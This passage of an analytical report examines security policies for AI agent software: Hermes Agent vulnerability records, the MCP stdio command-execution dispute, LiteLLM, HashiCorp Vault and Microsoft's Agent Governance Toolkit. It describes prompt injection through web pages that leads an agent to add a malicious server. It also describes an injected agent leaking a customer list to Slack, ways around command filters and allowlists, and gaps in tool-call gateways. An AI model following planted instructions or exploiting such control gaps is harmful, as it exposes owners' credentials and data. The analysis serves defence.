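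Nine records did appear on a single day, 24 May, but they cannot be the source of the claim because Repello AI published its analysis on 2 May. They are still a good test of the policy. Each record gives only a function name and a brief description of the flaw, so some of the verdicts below depend on details the records omit.

| Record | Score | What failed | Verdict under the June policy |
|---|---|---|---|
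| CVE-2026-9350 | 7.3 | Approval gate during batch runs | Reject as a heuristic |
| CVE-2026-9353 | 7.3 | Skills Guard | Reject as a heuristic |
| CVE-2026-9366 | 7.3 | Scan for injections in context files | Reject as a heuristic |
| CVE-2026-9367 | 7.3 | Detection of dangerous commands | Reject as a heuristic |
| CVE-2026-9351 | 6.5 | Block on what the file-reading tool may open | Reject if the shell can open the same file |
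| CVE-2026-9368 | 7.3 | Environment variables in the code-execution tool | Accept if credentials leaked |
| CVE-2026-9352 | 5.3 | Environment variables passed to shell commands | Accept if credentials leaked |
| CVE-2026-9354 | 6.5 | Escaping of messages to Slack and Mattermost | Accept if it breaks a documented rule for output |
| CVE-2026-9369 | 5.3 | Reading of a setting that controls plugins | Probably accept |

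Four of the five records with the highest score concern controls that the maintainers do not count as boundaries. The record they would most likely accept has one of the two lowest scores, and *CVE-2026-9369* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), gives it only 1.9 under the newer version 4 of the scoring system. An owner who used the scores to decide what to fix first would mostly patch filters.

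The timing complicates the verdicts because the affected releases date from April, when the policy still called the approval gate a core boundary. NVD's *CVE-2026-9367 Detail* describes a flaw in the function that recognises dangerous commands, which was fair to report as a vulnerability under that policy. The researchers may have relied on the gate's status as a boundary, which the maintainers dropped around the time the records appeared.

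### The Skills Guard record

CVE-2026-9353 concerns a gap in how Skills Guard recognises multi-word injection phrases. According to GCVE (2026), the record appeared on 24 May and refers to VulDB, a private vulnerability database that also issues CVE numbers. The Python community's advisory database later copied the record. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2509* (2026) shows that copy with two scores, 7.3 under version 3 of the scoring system and 5.5 under version 4. Because the two scores differ, vuln.today's *CVE-2026-9353* (2026) changed its displayed rating from high to medium on 26 May.

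Neither score describes the risk well. Both rate the attack as needing no user action, although a skill normally does nothing until somebody installs it. Both also rate the impact as low, although an installed malicious skill can read the credentials in the agent's memory and use every tool the agent has. The scoring system measures what an attacker gains by defeating a component, but Skills Guard is only an aid to the owner's review.

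The record also includes the statement that the vendor "did not respond in any way". But GitLab's *CVE-2026-9353* (2026) links to a code change in the project's own repository, and OSV lists version 0.15.0 as fixed. The maintainers seem to have followed their policy for heuristics by improving the scanner without publishing an advisory. The same statement about the vendor appears in 28 of the 41 records on stack.watch, so it is weak evidence that the maintainers ignored a flaw.

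Another case, CVE-2026-14617 (scored 3.1), concerns a filter that strips the model's reasoning from messages and could miss tags with unusual capitalisation. The maintainers wrote that "the analysis and the fix are both sound" but that a dedicated fix was not worth the effort of maintaining it.

### Records the policy would accept

Other records fit the policy easily. Hermes Agent before version 0.16.0 had a flaw much like ClawJacked. A web page could reach the agent's local interface through DNS rebinding, in which an attacker's domain name starts to point at the visitor's own computer. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Hermes-Agent package* explains that the checks on a request's origin did not run for WebSocket connections. Version 0.16.0 also fixed the permissions on two files that other accounts on the computer could read, one of which held the secrets that authenticate incoming web requests.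 The policy relies on the operating system to separate local users, and the old permissions removed that separation.

The project also repeated OpenClaw's mistake of trusting names that users can change. According to vuln.today's *Nousresearch*, the adapter for the SimpleX messaging service accepted a sender whose self-chosen display name matched one on the owner's list of permitted callers. A caller who wasn't on the list could therefore get in, which breaches the second in-scope rule.

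One later case shows where the policy's categories overlap. In versions before 0.17.0, the guard on the file-writing tool did not protect the agent's credential store, so a malicious message could get the model to overwrite it. OSV's *CVE-2026-82020* (2026) lists VulnCheck as the issuer, and the score is 7.6. The maintainers fixed the flaw, although the June policy puts it out of scope on a default installation because the shell can write to the same file. The April policy would probably have treated it as in scope, since it made an exception for write restrictions that the approval gate also enforced on the shell.

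Two other records describe tools that stayed available after the operator had disabled them. The policy does not count a tool allowlist as containment, which is a reason to reject these reports. But an operator who turns off the agent's memory can reasonably expect it to be off, which is a reason to accept them under the fourth rule. A report that a setting does nothing describes a software bug, and the maintainers could accept it without promising that the model can't get around restrictions that are only heuristics.

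The webhook flaw of October 2026 is harder to classify. An attacker who held the secret for one incoming web route could obtain the tools of a more privileged route. According to the policy, Hermes Agent does not give callers within one adapter different capabilities, but the software evidently lets owners assign different tools to different routes. An owner who did so would expect each route's callers to be limited to the tools assigned to that route.

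### Whose definition should decide

The maintainers' strongest argument is that an advisory for a heuristic misleads the people who act on it. An owner who upgrades Hermes Agent because of the Skills Guard record may expect to be protected, but the upgraded scanner catches only a few more phrases, and a hostile author can still write a skill that passes it. Any pattern list has further gaps, so researchers could file such records indefinitely, and each would compete for attention with flaws like the DNS rebinding attack. Repello AI's count of CVEs does not hold up, but the company makes the compatible argument that most of the risk comes from the agent's architecture and that patching individual flaws will not remove it.

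However, a CVE record serves the software's users, whatever its makers intended. Many users rely on the approval gate because a default installation has nothing else between the model and the shell. If only flaws within a vendor's scope got CVE numbers, any vendor could reduce its count by relabelling a control, and the change between April and June shows how quickly a vendor can relabel one. An outside database such as VulDB gives users a record that does not depend on the vendor's current wording.

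Vulnerability records could help address both arguments by stating what kind of control failed. A CVE entry for Skills Guard could note that the maintainers regard it as an aid to review and that the update does not make unreviewed skills safe. Owners would then learn of the gap without mistaking the fix for containment. VulDB's entry has no such note, although the maintainers' public policy provides the information.

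The maintainers could help by making a small edit to the security page in Hermes Agent's documentation. As of November 2026, the page still opened with a promise to cover "every security boundary", then listed eight layers, including the approval gate and the scan for injections in project files. An owner who reads only that page will trust both. A researcher who bypasses either could also cite the page to argue that the bypass is a vulnerability, because the maintainers' policy counts behaviour that contradicts the documentation as one.

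## The Model Context Protocol and the dispute over starting local servers

The maintainers of OpenClaw and Hermes Agent each write a threat model for software they control. The tool servers that Hermes Agent starts on the owner's machine follow a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose maintainers have to write for products they have never seen. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, Anthropic created MCP in late 2024 and gave it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. OpenAI, Google and most makers of AI coding tools have adopted it. Anthropic still maintains the reference software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that developers use to build MCP into their products.

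### How a client starts a server

HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* defines the three pieces of software in an MCP connection. The host is the AI application, such as a desktop assistant. The client is the part of the host that discovers tools and passes on the model's calls. The server is a separate program that offers and runs the tools. In the example assistant, the gateway would be the host, and the mail tool could be a server.

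A client can reach a server over HTTP or stdio. With stdio, the client starts the server as a program on its own computer and exchanges messages with it through the program's standard input and output streams. A stdio server doesn't listen on a network port, so other users of the same computer have no port to connect to. For this reason, the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends stdio to developers whose servers will run locally.

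To start a server, the client needs a command, its arguments and any environment variables. A typical configuration names the Python interpreter and the file that contains the server. The SDK passes these settings to the operating system, which runs the program, usually with the same privileges as the client. The client and server then perform a handshake to confirm that both support MCP. If the configuration names a program that isn't an MCP server, the handshake fails and the client reports an error, but the program has already run.

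The handshake probably can't happen before the program starts, since a program has to run to show that it speaks MCP. A malicious server could also complete the handshake correctly, so a successful handshake is not evidence that the program is safe. A useful check has to examine either the command, before the client runs it, or the person who supplied it.

### What the project's trust model covers

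The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* summarises a longer file, SECURITY.md, in the specification's repository. A flaw in the specification or an official SDK counts as a vulnerability if, for example, it lets someone bypass a login, inject code, escape a sandbox, steal a token or reach another tenant's data. SECURITY.md sets out the trust model and lists intentional behaviours that the maintainers do not accept as vulnerabilities.

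One of the most common entries on that list covers attacks between a stdio client and its own server. The maintainers reason that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and that a malicious client already controls the process it started. They therefore treat reports that one can crash or hang the other as ordinary bugs. Such a bug becomes a security issue if an attacker can reach the same SDK code over a network, or if the attack escapes a sandbox. Operators who run a server with reduced privileges must enforce the restriction themselves, because the SDK's stdio transport "is not a sandbox".

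This exclusion is well drawn because it includes a reason and the conditions under which it stops applying, as Rescorla and Korver asked of internet standards. But it covers only the client and the server, and the 2026 dispute was about a third party, the one who fills in the command.

### OX Security's report and the replies

ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* describes how researchers at the security company OX Security found the problem while examining GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent. Users could add a stdio server to the agent by typing in a command. Any operating-system command the researchers entered ran on the machine hosting the agent, even when no server started. They first suspected a library from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, and then traced the behaviour to the official MCP code underneath.

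OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, whose author promotes a stricter gateway of his own. Anthropic replied that stdio servers work by starting the command and that "this design does represent a secure default". LangChain replied that application authors must validate untrusted input. The maintainers of FastMCP, a popular library for writing MCP servers, replied that stdio starts a program by design and pointed to the MCP specification.

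ITPro quotes another reply from Anthropic, which called the report invalid because the user has to approve "the file change". That argument applies to a coding assistant that asks before it edits its own list of servers, but not to a web service that takes a command from a stranger, because the machine's owner is never asked to approve anything.

Anthropic also amended the security policy to advise that developers use MCP adapters, and stdio ones in particular, "with caution". Accounts of the date differ. PolicyLayer's *MCP STDIO Command Injection* puts the change about a week after OX went public on 15 April. But flyingpenguin's post, written that day, already mentions the change and places it after OX's initial report to Anthropic. Unless the post was edited later, the amendment dates from between 7 January and 15 April. PolicyLayer may have mistakenly counted the week from publication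 instead of from the private report, which would put the change in mid-January.

The amendment gave developers little to act on because it advised caution without identifying which input to a web application is dangerous. A usable version would state that whoever controls the command can run any program with the application's privileges, and that an application must never take the command from a remote request.

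### What OX's figures count

The title of OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* gives two estimates of the problem's scale. They measure different things, and neither is a count of machines that an attacker could take over.

The 150 million is a count of package downloads. flyingpenguin lists 73 million for the MCP Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM, a proxy for calling language models, and 22 million for FastMCP. These add up to 152 million, so they probably account for the headline figure. Package registries count every download, including repeat downloads by test machines for each build. FastMCP depends on the official SDK, so one installation can be counted twice. Most importantly, the total includes downloads by developers who wrote the command into their program and never let anyone else change it.

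The researchers found the 7,374 public servers through Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. flyingpenguin describes them all as confirmed vulnerable, whereas OX's summary calls them "publicly accessible". As with the exposed OpenClaw panels, some may require a login. The figure of 200,000 is an estimate for the whole population, which OX gives as a maximum ("up to") and flyingpenguin as a minimum ("more than").

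OX's tests of individual products are much better evidence. The researchers ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers, made over 30 disclosures and obtained at least ten CVE numbers. Nine of the 11 MCP marketplaces they tried also accepted a harmless test server from them. The marketplace result is worrying, but it concerns a different problem, because a user who installs a malicious server has chosen to run it and a stricter SDK would still start it.

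### When the assumption holds

The two sides were mostly describing different deployments. Let *W* be everyone who can influence the command in a server's configuration, and *X* everyone entitled to run programs with the privileges of the software that starts it. Running the configured command is safe, in the sense that nobody gains a power they lacked, when

*W* ⊆ *X*.

If the owner of the example assistant adds a mail server to the configuration by hand, both sets contain only the owner, who could have run the same command in a terminal. Anthropic's reply is right for this case. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes many products in which *W* had grown.

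| Product | Who could influence the command | Who was entitled to run programs there |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant whose owner edits the configuration | The owner | The owner |
| LangFlow, a tool for building agents, when exposed to the internet | Anyone who could reach its web page | Whoever ran the server |
| Bisheng, a platform for AI applications | Anyone who registered an account | The platform's operator |
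| The hosted versions of DocsGPT and Letta | A user who altered the request their browser sent | The company hosting the service |
| Windsurf, a code editor with an AI agent | The author of a web page that the agent read | The editor's user |

LangFlow, which IBM owns, was meant for local use, but OX found 915 copies of it on the internet. Its maintainers could call these unsupported configurations, much as OpenClaw's do. The companies behind DocsGPT and Letta can't make that defence, because they ran the vulnerable services themselves. Their web pages offered only network connections to MCP servers, but the software behind the pages still accepted stdio, so a user could change the connection type in the request and add a command. OX labels the DocsGPT attack "MITM", for man in the middle, though the attackers only had to edit their own traffic, not intercept a victim's. Both companies have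 since fixed their hosted services.

Windsurf shows how *W* can grow without anyone exposing a server. The agent could write to the file that lists the editor's MCP servers. Hidden instructions in a web page led it to add an entry, and the editor ran the new entry's command without asking the user. OpenClaw's settings tool had the same weakness. In its summary, OX also lists Cursor, another AI code editor, as open to attacks that need no click, but elsewhere on the same page it states that only Windsurf could be attacked without any action by the user. Cursor and the other assistants ask for approval before changing the file, and their makers declined to treat the problem as a vulnerability.

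An approval request keeps *W* small only if the user can tell what they are approving. According to OX, users could accept the change without knowing what the new configuration would do. The protocol's stricter guidance requires a client that lets users add a local server with one click to display the entire command, warn that it will run code on the user's system, and wait for explicit approval. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server*, which proposed these rules, cites the consent dialogs that Visual Studio Code and Cursor had already adopted. The rules suit a program on the user's own computer but not a web service like Bisheng, where the attacker would be the person reading the dialog.

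### One flaw, layer by layer

LiteLLM is a gateway that companies place between their software and language model providers. It can also connect to MCP servers, and has two web endpoints for previewing a server before saving it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) reports that both endpoints accepted a complete stdio configuration, including the command, from anyone with a valid LiteLLM key. LiteLLM then ran the command on its host machine with its own privileges. The flaw affected versions from 1.74.2 until the fix in 1.83.7.

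Each layer relied on the one above it to prevent misuse. The operating system runs a program when an account with the necessary rights requests it, without checking whether the request is sensible. The MCP SDK makes that request for the application, and its maintainers leave the application's author to decide who may choose the command. LiteLLM's code let every key holder choose it. A company that gives its staff keys to call models has little reason to suspect that each key also lets its holder run commands on the gateway's machine, which may hold the company's credentials for its model providers.

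The SDK's maintainers had never promised to check the command, so checking it was a non-goal for them. But LiteLLM's authentication is meant to limit what a key holder can do, and it failed to do so. The same SDK behaviour was therefore a vulnerability in LiteLLM.

Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, emphasise in their post *Security Update* that nobody could use the flaw without a valid key. The patch also requires the caller to be a proxy administrator, which reduces *W* to people who already control the gateway. Administrators can still add servers, so the patch makes trust in them a stated assumption.

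LiteLLM's post concerns a related record, CVE-2026-30623, which OX obtained for the function that saves a server. On a tracker run by the security company Intruder, that record has a score of 9.8, which assumes the attacker needs no privileges, although both OX and LiteLLM say the attacker must log in. A social media post on the same tracker says that the two flaws shared a root cause and an April fix, and that CVE-2026-42271 "made KEV in June". KEV is the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. If the post is right, it mattered in practice within weeks whether an attacker needed an ordinary key or an administrator's.

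### Who should have made the check

Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, defends the SDK's maintainers. All the affected products that Smimite lists are hosts, programs that start servers, and Smimite places the flaw in the hosts that let untrusted input reach the command. Smimite also examined an MCP server that Smimite's own team maintains and found no field for an attacker to fill in, because it never starts another server. On this view, OX's description of a flaw "at the core" of MCP is too broad. A developer of agent software, commenting on Tom's Hardware's report, added that restricting the command would achieve little when the attacker also wrote the server, because the malicious code could go in the server instead.

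OX Security's best argument explains how developers make the mistake. Any programmer who calls an operating-system function for running commands knows what it does, but the SDK takes the "parameters" of a server, and a developer who copies those fields into a web form may not realise that the form now accepts arbitrary commands. OX's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* complains that the SDK raised "no red flags" while developers wrote such code. The advisory also lists five CVEs that other researchers had obtained for the same kind of fault. One was in MCP Inspector, the protocol project's own testing tool, which makes it hard to blame the others on careless outsiders.

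OX proposed several changes to Anthropic, some of which would have given much more protection than others. A list of permitted programs in the SDK is the weakest. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, already had such a list and also stripped special characters, but OX bypassed it in one step by using a permitted program's option to run any command the caller supplies. Hermes Agent's command filters have the same problem with interpreters. A list of complete commands, from which users choose by name, is much stronger because users cannot compose new ones. It suits a hosted service with a fixed set of servers, but would be inconvenient for developers trying out a new server, who would have to register it first.

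The smallest proposed change was a flag, such as `allow_unsafe_command_execution`, which a developer would have to set before passing a variable command to the SDK. The flag would put the assumption in the code at the point where a developer is about to break it, and reviewers could search for it, though it would stop no attack by itself and some developers would set it without thinking. OpenClaw's settings that begin with "dangerously" serve the same purpose. Anthropic could have adopted the flag without conceding that the SDK was at fault, and its refusal is the least persuasive part of its position. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance published in May, takes a middle position. It holds that developers must enforce secure defaults in their implementations, and it also asks for clearer specifications.

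Some vendors answered instead that their product runs the command inside a sandbox. *W* stays the same size, but *X* grows, since every user may run what they like in their own environment. OX accepts that such a sandbox protects other users' data, but points out that an attacker can still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or relay traffic. This costs the operator money, which is a much smaller problem than a stolen database.

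### The Vault MCP server

HashiCorp had an easier task because its threat model covers one product. Vault is HashiCorp's software for storing passwords, keys and other secrets, and the Vault MCP server lets a model read and manage them. The threat model lists five dangers:

- hallucination, where the model produces false information
- prompt injection
- tool poisoning, where a tool's description contains hidden instructions
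- a "rug pull", where a remote server changes its tools after the user has approved them
- tool shadowing, where a malicious server overrides the tools of a trusted one

It then names a single exclusion, the foundation model, meaning HashiCorp does not cover weaknesses in the underlying model or its training data.

The narrow scope lets HashiCorp recommend controls that work whatever the model does. The operator can turn off the tools that create, change or delete secrets. The user is supposed to supply a Vault token with limited permissions, never a shared or root token, so that Vault rejects requests that exceed those permissions even if instructions injected through an email have taken over the model. The MCP project can't offer an equivalent, because it doesn't know what a given server is connected to.

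The exclusion is unclear about hallucination, which is a weakness of the underlying model but also appears on the list of dangers, where the only remedy is for users to check the output. An operator therefore can't tell whether a secret deleted after a hallucinated instruction is HashiCorp's problem. None of the recommendations deals with tool shadowing, which takes place in the host, where the Vault server has no control. The list also leaves out an attacker who edits the host's configuration to replace the command that starts the Vault server, an attack that OX reported in other products. HashiCorp relies on the host to prevent this and should state that assumption.

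The advice in one version of the page not to disable `VAULT_SKIP_VERIFY` is a more serious mistake than any of these omissions. That option turns off the check of the Vault server's certificate, so an operator who follows the advice literally leaves the check off and could send the token to an impostor.

### The July revision

The MCP project released a new revision of the protocol on 28 July 2026. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026), who builds agent systems for companies, calls it the largest revision since the protocol's launch and argues that it moves enforcement from the protocol to the developers and operators who use it. Adversa AI's *Top MCP security resources* (2026) is more positive. It says the revision mainly strengthens authorisation, making a gateway the place where a company enforces its policy.

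The change to sessions supports Kale's reading. Under earlier versions, a server could assign each connection a session identifier. The new protocol has no sessions, so a server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping cart, issues a handle that the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. Anyone who obtains another user's handle can try to use it. The guidance therefore forbids servers from accepting a handle as proof of identity and recommends tying each handle to the user named in a verified login token. An MCP server may have thousands of users with no reason to trust each other, unlike the operators of one OpenClaw gateway. If the server's developer doesn't check whom a handle belongs to, those users can reach each other's data.

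The revision did much less for stdio. The accompanying guidance still describes stdio as "not inherently vulnerable". It warns about products in which a separate proxy starts the servers, because an attacker who gets code running in the client can steal the proxy's token and make the proxy run any command. For these products it recommends sandboxes, logs of every launch and extra authorisation for dangerous commands, but does not require them, unlike the consent dialog for one-click installation, which is mandatory.

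Stricter authorisation can't fill this gap, because the protocol's authorisation rules apply only to HTTP connections. The charter of the Model Context Protocol's Security Interest Group, which reviews threats and proposals, notes this limit and makes the isolation of stdio servers part of the group's work. The group also plans to study how clients can verify the programs they start, and to maintain a shared threat model for the protocol. Its charter excludes hardening guides for particular products, so the maintainers of a gateway like LiteLLM must still decide for themselves who may set the command that starts a server.

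## Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and its published limitations

The MCP project leaves each product to decide which tool calls may run. On 2 April 2026 Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software for making that decision. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes seven packages, available in five programming languages. One is a policy engine that checks an agent's actions against written rules before they run. Others give agents cryptographic identities or shut down agents that misbehave. The toolkit also has a gateway for MCP traffic. Microsoft presented the toolkit as the first to address all ten risks on a list for AI agents from OWASP, a non-profit that ranks common software security risks.

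Microsoft also published a specification for the gateway, a threat model and a page of known limitations. Microsoft is franker on the limitations page than most vendors would be, and some of what it says there contradicts what it wrote elsewhere.

### The checks on a tool call

Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025) is a draft specification that every version of the gateway must follow. It is dated July 2025, although the project's release notes list it among the specifications published in May 2026. When the model proposes a call, the gateway takes the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments, and works through five steps:

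1. If the tool is on the forbidden list, refuse the call.
2. If the permitted list has any entries and the tool is not one of them, refuse.
3. If the tool is on the list of sensitive tools, ask for approval. Refuse if the answer is no, if it is still pending, or if nobody has set up a way to ask.
4. If the operator has set a rate limit and the agent has used up its budget, refuse.
5. Otherwise, allow the call.

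Suppose the owner of the example assistant puts this gateway in front of the mail server. The owner permits searching and sending, marks sending as sensitive, and forbids deletion. A search runs at once, while a reply to the supplier waits for the owner's approval. The gateway refuses a deletion even if somebody later adds it to the permitted list by mistake, because the forbidden list takes precedence.

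Approval comes before the rate limit, so a request that the owner refuses uses none of the agent's budget. A manipulated model could keep asking until the owner gives in or clicks the wrong button. This order also contradicts the specification's requirement that every intercepted call consume one unit of the budget.

The toolkit's policy engine follows a different order. According to Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), its default check covers human approval first, then the permitted tools, forbidden patterns in the arguments, and the number of calls so far. If the operator has required human approval, this check refuses the call without asking anyone. An operator who moves a rule from one component to the other should therefore test it again.

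In both cases the software only returns a decision. The code that connects the agent to its tools must request that decision before every call and obey it, so complete mediation depends on whoever writes that code.

### The scan of the response

After a tool runs, the gateway scans the result before the model reads it. It looks for markers that imitate system instructions, phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", credentials, personal data, and web addresses that seem to carry sensitive data in their parameters. By default the gateway blocks a flagged result, but the operator can set it to remove the suspicious parts or only log the finding.

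The specification counts email addresses as personal data, so this default, taken literally, would block nearly every mailbox search by the example assistant. Removing the suspicious parts would delete the supplier's address, which the assistant needs for its reply, and only logging them would let injected instructions through along with the addresses. The gateway accepts a custom scanner, and an owner whose assistant searches a mailbox would probably need one.

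Hermes Agent's maintainers would call this scan a heuristic, since an attacker can avoid the listed phrases. Microsoft wrote in an April 2026 post about MCP that poisoned outputs "are caught at the boundary", but it says on its limitations page that the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning. Operators should base their plans on the limitations page.

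The gateway also inspects tool descriptions, where a malicious server can hide instructions. It stores a hash of each description and parameter list and raises a critical alert if either changes. A separate component, the drift detector, compares the same tools but rates a changed description as merely informational. An operator who watches only the drift detector could overlook a change that the gateway flags as critical.

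### The threat model

Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* describes four trust boundaries. The first is between agents and the people who give them prompts, approvals and configuration, and most prompt injection and social engineering enters there. The second is between agents and other agents, which exchange requests and credentials with them and may be impostors. The third is between agents and the tools they call. Microsoft considers this boundary the riskiest because a bypass can lead to code execution or data theft. The fourth is between agents and the platform around them, such as package registries and release pipelines.

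The document then sorts threats by STRIDE, a long-established checklist named after its six categories.

| Threat type | Example in the toolkit | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A malicious agent impersonates a trusted one | Cryptographic identities, trust scores |
| Tampering | Someone alters a policy, log or software package | Signatures, logs whose entries are chained by hashes |
| Repudiation | A user or agent denies having taken a risky action | Audit logs, records of approvals |
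| Information disclosure | An agent leaks secrets through a tool or message | Narrow permissions, filtering of content |
| Denial of service | Agents run away or failures spread between them | Automatic cut-offs, a kill switch, rate limits |
| Elevation of privilege | An agent acts outside its intended scope | Privilege levels, permitted and forbidden lists, approvals |

The table is useful for thinking about a system, but it is not a full threat model. It includes little about what each attacker can already do. Unlike Microsoft's criteria for Windows, it does not identify which failures the project would treat as vulnerabilities, so an operator who finds a way around a trust score can't tell from the table whether to expect a security update.

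The list of residual risks is more useful. It includes policies that are valid but too permissive, people who approve unsafe actions under time pressure, and plugins that misbehave within their permitted scope.

Naming a defence also doesn't show that it works. In April, Microsoft listed execution rings, its system of privilege levels, as the toolkit's answer to unwanted code execution. Microsoft's *Releases* describes the rings as "previously stubs", meaning placeholder code, in the notes for version 3.6.0, dated 12 May. Microsoft had therefore been advertising an unfinished protection for nearly six weeks.

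### Actions, not reasoning

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* begins with the most important limit, which is that the toolkit governs what agents do, such as calling tools, and not what they "think or say". It can stop an agent from deleting a file, but it cannot tell whether the content an agent passes to a permitted tool is true, and it does not connect a series of permitted actions that together cause harm.

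Microsoft's example is an agent that may both read a database and post to Slack, a workplace chat service. A sample policy for the gateway might look like this:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Permitted tools | `read_database`, `send_slack_message` |
| Forbidden tools | `delete_file` |
| Sensitive tools | none |
| Rate limit | 100 calls in five minutes |

Suppose an injected instruction leads the agent to read the customer list. The gateway allows the call because the tool is not forbidden, is on the permitted list, needs no approval, and uses only one of 100 allowed calls. The agent then posts the list to a public channel. The gateway runs the same checks and allows this call too. The audit log shows two permitted calls and no violation.

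Tightening the rules for individual calls does not solve this. A gateway that judges each call alone allows any sequence whose calls it would allow individually. To stop a read followed by a post, it would have to refuse one of the two calls, even when that call was harmless. The only remaining clue is the text of the message, so the gateway would have to recognise customer data by reading it.

The page suggests several mitigations. Forbidden patterns can catch card numbers but not a plain list of customers and what they bought. A cap on the number of calls would stop the leak only if it were set to one, because the leak takes two calls. Restricting the domains to which an agent may send data would not help, because the operator has approved Slack. The gateway's response scan might stop the leak at the first step if the records contain email addresses, but it would then also block every legitimate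 query for those records.

Requiring approval for each post would work better, provided the approver reads the message and recognises the data. An operator could also split the work between agents so that the one with database access cannot post.

The same page describes a similar leak under the heading of knowledge, in which an agent finds a confidential personnel document with a permitted search tool, then summarises it in a permitted Slack message. This leak is harder to catch with pattern matching because the summary may share no wording with the original. Microsoft says the toolkit does not track which documents influenced a message or enforce their confidentiality labels.

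Version 3.5.0, released on 8 May 2026, added a process in which an agent declares its plan, someone approves it, and the toolkit checks whether the agent departs from it. This helps if the agent was supposed to do something unrelated, but less if the approved plan was to read the database and post a summary, since the leak involves the same two steps. The same release added rules that apply to several agents together, but these cover rates and numbers of simultaneous actions. Version 4.1.0, released on 9 June, added rules based on time and cost. The limitations page still lists declared plans and rules about sequences of actions as work in progress.

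A more promising change is the Agent Control Specification, which Microsoft plans to use as the policy language in the toolkit's next version. The announcement gives almost the same example, a Slack credential that is safe for posting a meeting summary but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Under the new specification, data and tools can carry security labels, and rules can depend on what the agent has already accessed.

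However, each check is still independent of the last, so the host has to pass in the session's history every time. If a developer forgets to record the database query, the history contains nothing sensitive and the rule allows the post. The protection therefore depends on bookkeeping code outside the policy engine, and the operator should count that code as part of the trusted computing base.

The limitations page also corrects two impressions readers could get from Microsoft's other publications. The audit log records what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded, although Microsoft promised a record of each "execution outcome" in its April post on MCP. The advertised delay of less than 0.1 milliseconds covers only evaluating rules. When agents on different machines communicate, Microsoft expects 5 to 50 milliseconds per interaction, mostly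 for verifying signatures and crossing the network.

### Failing closed and allowing by default

Microsoft's policy engine fails closed, meaning that it refuses an action after any unexpected error, and no setting changes this. *ADR 0013* (2026), the record of this design decision from 10 April, explains that if errors led to permission, an attacker who could trigger one, for example with malformed input, could bypass every rule. Microsoft accepts that a badly written rule will sometimes block legitimate work, because people will notice and fix it.

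This is a good decision, but it applies only when something breaks. A permissive default takes effect when the software is working as designed and nobody has told it what to refuse. The toolkit's documents describe both, along with some errors that are treated as successes.

| Situation | What happens | Type of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The policy engine hits an unexpected error | It refuses the action | Fails closed |
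| A tool needs approval but nobody can be asked | The gateway refuses the call | Fails closed |
| The permitted list is empty | The gateway allows every tool that is not forbidden | Permissive default |
| No policy is loaded | The policy engine allows the action | Permissive default |
| The gateway sees a server's tools for the first time | They become the baseline for later comparison | Permissive default |
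| Every external policy service reports an error | The default action applies, which is normally to allow | Error leading to permission |
| The vulnerability database is unreachable | The feed returns an empty list and logs the error | Error resembling a clean result |

The rule about empty lists is the strangest. Let *T* be all available tools, *A* the permitted list and *D* the forbidden list. The tools that pass the first two checks are

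*A* \ *D* if *A* has any entries, and *T* \ *D* if *A* is empty.

Each tool an operator removes from *A* restricts the agent further, but removing the last one lets the agent use every tool outside *D*. An operator hurrying to lock down a misbehaving agent could make this mistake. The policy engine treats its own list of permitted tools the same way, although it has a separate setting that turns off all tool calls. An empty list also violates the gateway specification's principle that unknown agents have "no tool access until explicitly granted".

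The toolkit allows every action when the policy file is missing, probably so that developers can install it without breaking an agent that already works. This makes security optional, although the launch post argued that security should be the default because "optional security tends to go unadopted". Microsoft gives the example of a developer who adds the toolkit and forgets to load the policy files. The dashboard then reports the agent as "governed" although no rule is in force.

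Operators can avoid this by using strict mode, which refuses any action that no rule permits. The commands `agt audit` and `agt doctor` check whether policies are loaded and the installation is complete. A developer who forgot the policy files may well forget these commands too, so the startup warning Microsoft says it is building would help more than either.

If a deny rule refers to information that a call does not include, the policy engine treats the condition as false and skips the rule. A rule that denies access to agents with a certain label will therefore not stop an agent with no label. If the default is "allow", the call goes through unless another rule blocks it. The engine treats the condition as false whether the information is irrelevant or somebody left it out.

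The entry on external policy services contradicts the decision record. Companies can keep some of their rules in separate policy software, which the engine consults when none of its own rules match. If one service reports an error, the engine tries the next, and if they all do, it applies the default action. Elsewhere, the same specification requires a refusal after errors in communicating with these services. The two passages might be compatible if the first covers errors that a service reports in its reply and the second covers failures that the engine doesn't handle. For an operator, both are outages, and under the usual default an outage of the first kind would disable every rule kept in the external services. Changing the default action to "deny" prevents this.

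Microsoft describes the vulnerability feed as failing closed, even though a failed lookup returns an empty list, the same result as for software with no known flaws. There is a reasonable case for not blocking tools when a lookup fails, since an outage at a public database could otherwise stop every agent in a company. But the feed could still report the result as unknown, so that the operator would not mistake an outage for a finding of no known flaws.

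Trusting the first version of a tool is a common compromise, because there is no earlier version to compare it with. This protects against an honest server that later changes, but not against one that was malicious from the start. If the stored baseline is lost, the next version the gateway sees becomes the new baseline without an alert. Operators can avoid both problems by reviewing the tools themselves and storing the reviewed version as the baseline.

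### What outsiders found

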